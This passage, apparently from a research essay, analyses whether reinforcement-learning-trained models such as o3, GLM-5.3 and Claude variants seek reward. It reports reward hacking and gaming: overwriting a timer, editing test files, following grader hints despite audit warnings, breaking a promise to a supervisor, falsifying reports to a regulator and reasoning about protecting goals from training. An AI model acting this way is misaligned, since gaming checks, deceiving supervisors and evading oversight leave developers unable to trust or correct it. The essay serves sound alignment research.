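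He would not accept a model's own words as proof either. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training text. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* is similarly cautious about o3's reasoning late in its training. Some people had called the model "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker", and the commenter replied that "we can't tell what it is".

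Turner's distinction supports his own thesis better than it rebuts Cotra's argument. He wrote the 2022 essay against people who he thought assumed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition, and he names the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio. Cotra's argument was about models that learn to exploit their graders' mistakes, whatever their final goals. Specification gaming is a large part of her worry.

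### The task and the timer

One commenter on Turner's post took a position between the two, arguing that models like o3 really "want" to "solve the task" and will do strange things that training never rewarded if those things fit their sense of solving it. In the commenter's view, "the task" for such a model is closer to reward than to what people intended, since tampering with the tests can count as solving it. The commenter doubted that o3 would seize the reward mechanism itself, or that it wanted to solve tasks far beyond certain coding work, but warned that if the trend continued, reinforcement learning could become unsafe for much the same reasons as it would if models wanted reward itself.

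Another commenter raised the case of an AI that was told to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer to return zeros. The commenter thought this looked more like Turner's reward optimisation than his specification gaming, and wondered whether the distinction was natural. Byrnes replied that it helps to ask where in the causal chain the AI intervenes. He would treat the timer, like a camera, as an input to the reward function rather than part of it, though he agreed that there are probably edge cases.

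That doesn't settle the matter in Turner's favour, because Everitt and colleagues count interference with the reward function's inputs as tampering, which includes o3's false timings. Under Turner's definition, the false timings can still be specification gaming, since a model might fake the time to finish the task without ever thinking about the reward recorded in training.

Some commenters asked why the distinction matters if both kinds of model cheat. One answer was that if a model seeks the reward itself, it becomes much more important for developers to secure the system that computes it.

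### How far the hacks support reward-seeking

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Of the three models described earlier, one hardcodes out of habit, one wants the tests to pass or the task to count as solved, and one wants reward. The table uses invented numbers and treats the two observations separately. Updating on an observation means multiplying the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of that observation under it, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

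| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of hardcoding | Probability after hardcoding | Chance of inventing a fake timer | Probability after the fake timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 40% | 0.80 | 37% | 0.05 | 7% |
| Wants the task to count as solved | 40% | 0.90 | 42% | 0.40 | 57% |
| Wants reward | 20% | 0.90 | 21% | 0.50 | 36% |

Hardcoding barely changes the probabilities, because a model of any of the three kinds would do it. The fake timer is strong evidence against habit, unless training had already taught the model that trick. It raises the probability of reward-seeking from 20% to 36%, but it also raises the probability of the middle explanation, so the odds between those two hardly change. o3's task asked for a short time and based the score on it, so a model had a reason to fake the time whether it wanted to achieve the stated aim or get a high score.

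The visible scoring code adds little evidence for reward-seeking. A model that seeks reward can exploit code it can read, but so can one that aims to pass the tests, and seeing a test may trigger a habit. o3's persistence after the warning about copying is, if anything, slight evidence against reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model that took the warning as a description of the grading should have stopped. o3 may have relied on the scoring code over the warning, or it may have been following a habit.

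Results from the 2026 study's multiple-choice settings come closest to separating the last two explanations. In one setting, the prompt stated that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer, and models often chose it. This setting has no tests to pass and nothing to hardcode, but a model trying to do what the user wants might take the hint as a request. Carlsmith foresaw this problem with telling a model that bad behaviour will earn reward.

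The hacking of 2025 and 2026 is therefore strong evidence that models flexibly pursue high scores or passing results, rather than having only learned a set of tricks. It is only weak evidence that they want reward rather than wanting the task to count as solved. Readers who started from Mallen's argument about selection and readers who started from Turner's doubts can therefore look at the same transcripts and still disagree about which of these two things the models want.

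## Testing whether models act on what they believe is rewarded

Transcripts of cheating can't show whether a model cheats to have its task count as solved or to get the score. Researchers can learn more by changing what the model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same. A change in behaviour would then show that the belief was part of the cause.

### An instruction and a hint that disagree

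*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes tests in which the prompt tells the model to give one kind of number but includes a hint that an odd number would earn reward. The gaming rate is the share of answers that follow the hint. The researchers compared three versions of OpenAI's o3: the released model and two checkpoints, which are copies saved early and late in a run of reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities. The late checkpoint had the highest gaming rate under every wording of the instructions the researchers tried.

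A commenter asked whether safety training explained the lower rate in the released model. The reply was that it probably did, but nobody knew how much of the drive towards reward the training had removed and how much it had only masked.

The late checkpoint was not just following the most conspicuous text in the prompt. When the researchers labelled the hint as a cost or a loss instead of a reward, the model ignored it. As training went on, the model exploited hints labelled "score" or "grade" more often. The researchers also wrote one hint in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, and the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it.

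Confusion about the user's wishes doesn't explain the result either. The researchers added a statement that exploiting the hint would be misaligned, and then increasingly emphatic instructions not to do it. The late checkpoint still sometimes exploited the hint. It also did so when told that an audit was almost certain, and when warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation. In some of these cases, the model reasoned that the warning was a bluff, because nobody would review so much data.

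This persistence counts against the idea that the model took the hint as a request, which was the main doubt about Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. But it is hard to tell how the model interpreted the prompt. The researchers report that it repeatedly considered practically every plausible interpretation, so the gaming rate shows only which one it leaned towards at each checkpoint.

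### Putting the belief into the weights

A capable model may recognise any statement about graders in its prompt as a test. One model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that, so its apparent loyalty to users was itself reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid the problem by training the belief into the model beforehand. The work is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour. The method has four steps:

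1. The researchers pick a feature that code can have or lack, such as building a list with a comprehension (a single compact expression) instead of a for-loop. They also pick two authorities, for example the grader and the users.
2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents on each authority's preference, in the form of news articles, memos, academic papers and so on. The documents describe what the authority prefers and never how AI models respond, because otherwise the model could simply imitate the AIs it had read about.
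3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

Write f for the feature and ¬f for its opposite, G for the grader and D for the other authority. Then

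grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

The first term is how often the copy that believes the grader prefers f produces f, and the second is how often the other copy does. For example, if the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 25% (invented numbers), the gap is 80 − 25 = 55 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users' preferences would have a negative gap, and a model that used comprehensions 70% of the time whatever it believed would have a gap of zero.

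If a model already uses a feature 97% of the time, that rate can rise by at most 3 percentage points, so the researchers mostly compare log-odds, the scale on which training moved z in the hardcoding example. On that scale, 80% is about 1.39 and 25% is about −1.10, so the gap is about 2.49.

The researchers added the second authority because of a failure in early trials. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European Union law favors comprehensions. The model wrote comprehensions because it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law. Similarly, a model that aims to serve its users may learn that graders like comprehensions and infer that users do too. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences blocks that inference.

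### What o3 did with its new beliefs

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the capabilities-focused o3 run, which included no safety training. They used three style choices: whether code uses comprehensions or loops, whether it uses single or double quotation marks, and whether it catches errors or stops at them. They set the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another in all six possible pairs. Three styles, six pairs and two directions for each belief made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, which they ran on 14 sets of coding tasks.

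On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three rival authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the rivals changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to authorities in general. The researchers also concluded that the rise did not come from later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or from recalling them more often because they reasoned for longer. They do not know why the increase was clear on short Python problems but weaker or mixed on two other main sets of tasks, including the more realistic programming exercises.

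Using the wrong quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to complete a coding task with a tool it could use only after promising a supervisor never to use it.

The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

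These numbers fit the rival explanation, that o3 wants to solve the task, only if "solving the task" means doing whatever the grader accepts. That explanation is then hard to tell apart from reward-seeking in the broad sense. A model that wanted to finish the job regardless would have broken the promise under both beliefs. One that deferred to its developers would have broken it mainly when the leadership wanted the task finished, but the late checkpoint did the opposite.

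The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before the fine-tuning, so most of the change came from the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. That copy kept its promise even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. A developer who saw only that copy would have thought it was trustworthy.

### Checks on the method

Nobody knows o3's leanings in advance, so the researchers tried the method on models whose leanings they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps favoured the authority each version was trained to please. The version trained to please users was a partial failure, because it leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to its training,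 which had to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

A harder check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood's independent impression was that the gpt-oss model had internalized the training more deeply. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so these models had learned something about graders in general as well as how to edit tests.

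That doesn't make hacking a reliable sign of reward-seeking. Neither implies the other, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work. A model may hack out of habit, and a reward-seeker may never hack if its grader rewards good behaviour.

The style results have another possible explanation. In one example from the documents, graders treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise in Python. A model that wanted to write excellent code might use such a grader's preferences as a guide to quality, without caring about its approval. This could inflate a gap, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew during training, and it hardly applies to breaking a promise.

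Højmark and colleagues list other limits. The evidence of growth comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Fine-tuning on millions of words of fiction may change a model in unintended ways. Models that recalled the documents perfectly when questioned sometimes failed to use them during a task, so a small gap could mean either that a model does not seek reward or that it had not learned the documents well enough to act on them. A future model might also notice that the belief was implanted and hide its preferences.

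### Thoughts about graders in other models

No comparable experiment covers the newest commercial models, but their developers have looked for thoughts about graders during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a search through tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes. At fifty random points in each, a separate network translated the model's internal activity into a short English description, and a Claude model judged whether the description concerned a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the model's activity showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, including ones whose prompts did mention grading, the model seemed to adapt its behaviour to exploit the grader. Anthropic does not consider these rates precise and thinks the 5% could be too low.

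Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports how often the model showed awareness of its grader in coding environments. Anthropic had sorted the environments beforehand by how much they might tempt a model to exploit a grader that is itself a model. Awareness of the grader was more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. It increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. In one transcript, Mythos 5 found the reference solution in a project's history, copied from it, and presented the choice as ordinary engineering. The translation of its internal activity at that point described a need for the reasoning to look like good practice rather than like matching the grader.

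These translations can be wrong, and a model can be aware of a grader without being motivated by it, just as a student can know that an essay will be marked and still write what she believes. Anthropic found evidence that awareness of the grader shaped some of the model's behaviour, mainly superficial habits of communication, but saw no reason to think that this was significantly damaging the model's alignment. It ran these analyses on a version of the model that differed in important ways from the final one.

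*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasons about how training on its answers could shape its later behavior. It does this without being asked, on tasks that do not mention training. For example, it may reason that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later.

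A model that cares only about reward on the current episode has no reason to consider how training would change its goals. Carlsmith's schemer must consider this to protect its goals from training. In the examples Højmark and Newman give, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Their best guess is that this habit developed from reward-seeking and from elaborate reasoning about oversight during reinforcement learning. If so, reward-seeking could develop into something else, though the evidence is their reading of transcripts, not an experiment.

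### Reward as an end or as a means

On Carlsmith's account, a model that wants only a high score on the current episode is less dangerous than one that wants the score in order to gain power later, so it matters whether o3 sought reward for its own sake. Participants in the discussion under *A Toy Environment* disagreed directly about whether it did.

One commenter argued that the number test is an honest test and that o3's behavior on it revealed its motive. By this argument, a schemer would want developers to trust it and would be foolish to take a trivial reward in plain view, so only a model close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would do so.

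Another commenter, who had already said that nobody could tell what o3 was, doubted that the model thought it was revealing anything. Its reasoning was convoluted, and it often persuaded itself that it would not be caught or that the researchers secretly wanted it to exploit the hint. Up to that point, training had given it little reason to appear well behaved. A schemer might also have reasoned, correctly, that developers don't do expensive retraining because a model cheated in a toy problem. OpenAI did release o3, and the released model still hacks.

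The first commenter replied that this kind of hack would still be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer. That is reasonable for a capable schemer, but a model that reasons as confusedly as o3 did may not be coherent enough for the argument to apply. The sceptic did not think o3 was secretly pursuing a long-term goal either, since it was not capable of long tasks. The sceptic worried that people would see a model chase reward in a few simple tests and conclude that it could not be a schemer when more was at stake.

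The grader gap can't show whether a model loves reward itself or wants a good score now to avoid retraining. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition of reward-seeking covers both motives. In the invented example, a model with either motive would write comprehensions for a grader that likes them. Both models could produce the same 80% and 25%, and so the same gap of 55 points. Their behaviour should differ when the grader can no longer affect anything they care about, but the experiment measures only how they behave when they believe that a grader has a preference.

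### Turner's two forecasts

In December 2025, when Turner defended his thesis that reward is not what trained models want, he made two forecasts with conditions for judging them. He expects both to come out "no". The first comes out "yes" if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication demonstrates a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

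- **Choice:** given a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse kinds of task.
- **Origin:** this behaviour emerged from standard reinforcement learning, and not from an instruction to maximise reward or from fine-tuning on demonstrations of reward maximisation.
- **Target:** the system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function, manipulating stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task is not enough.

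The second forecast requires a "yes" on the first and at least one of three further results. Researchers could replicate the behaviour in a model that had never trained on text about AI. They could remove the stereotype of the badly behaved AI from the model, using a method that credible earlier work has shown to be reliable, and show that the behaviour persists. Or a credible analysis could show that the behaviour arose from reinforcement learning alone, rather than from the model imitating what it had read about misaligned AIs.

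The o3 results do not meet the first set of conditions. The 87% figure is above Turner's threshold, but a model that broke its promise also completed its task, so it never had to choose between the two. The number test comes closer, because the model disobeys the instruction in order to get the reward. But on a wider set of tests for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues report that the o3 checkpoints took actions targeted at the grader in only 39% to 42% of transcripts. The o3 run arguably meets the condition on origin, because the added documents contained neither instructions to maximise reward nor demonstrations of it. It does not meet the condition on the target, because changing quotation marks or deceiving a supervisor does not interfere with the reward signal.

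Redwood's hackers did interfere with the tests that graded them, and the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs and get their cheats past a scorer. Both come closer to Turner's third condition than o3 did. But nobody offered them Turner's choice across diverse tasks and measured how often they took the reward. On this evidence, the answer to the first forecast is therefore "no", and so is the answer to the second, which depends on the first.

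The conditions in Turner's two forecasts are narrower than the motive he set out to deny. A model that always obeyed its grader over its developers, but never tampered with the scoring system, would still leave both forecasts at "no". Turner noted that a model can also optimise reward without tampering, by choosing actions because they score well, and that nobody then had experimental data on this. The contrastive experiments have started to provide some.
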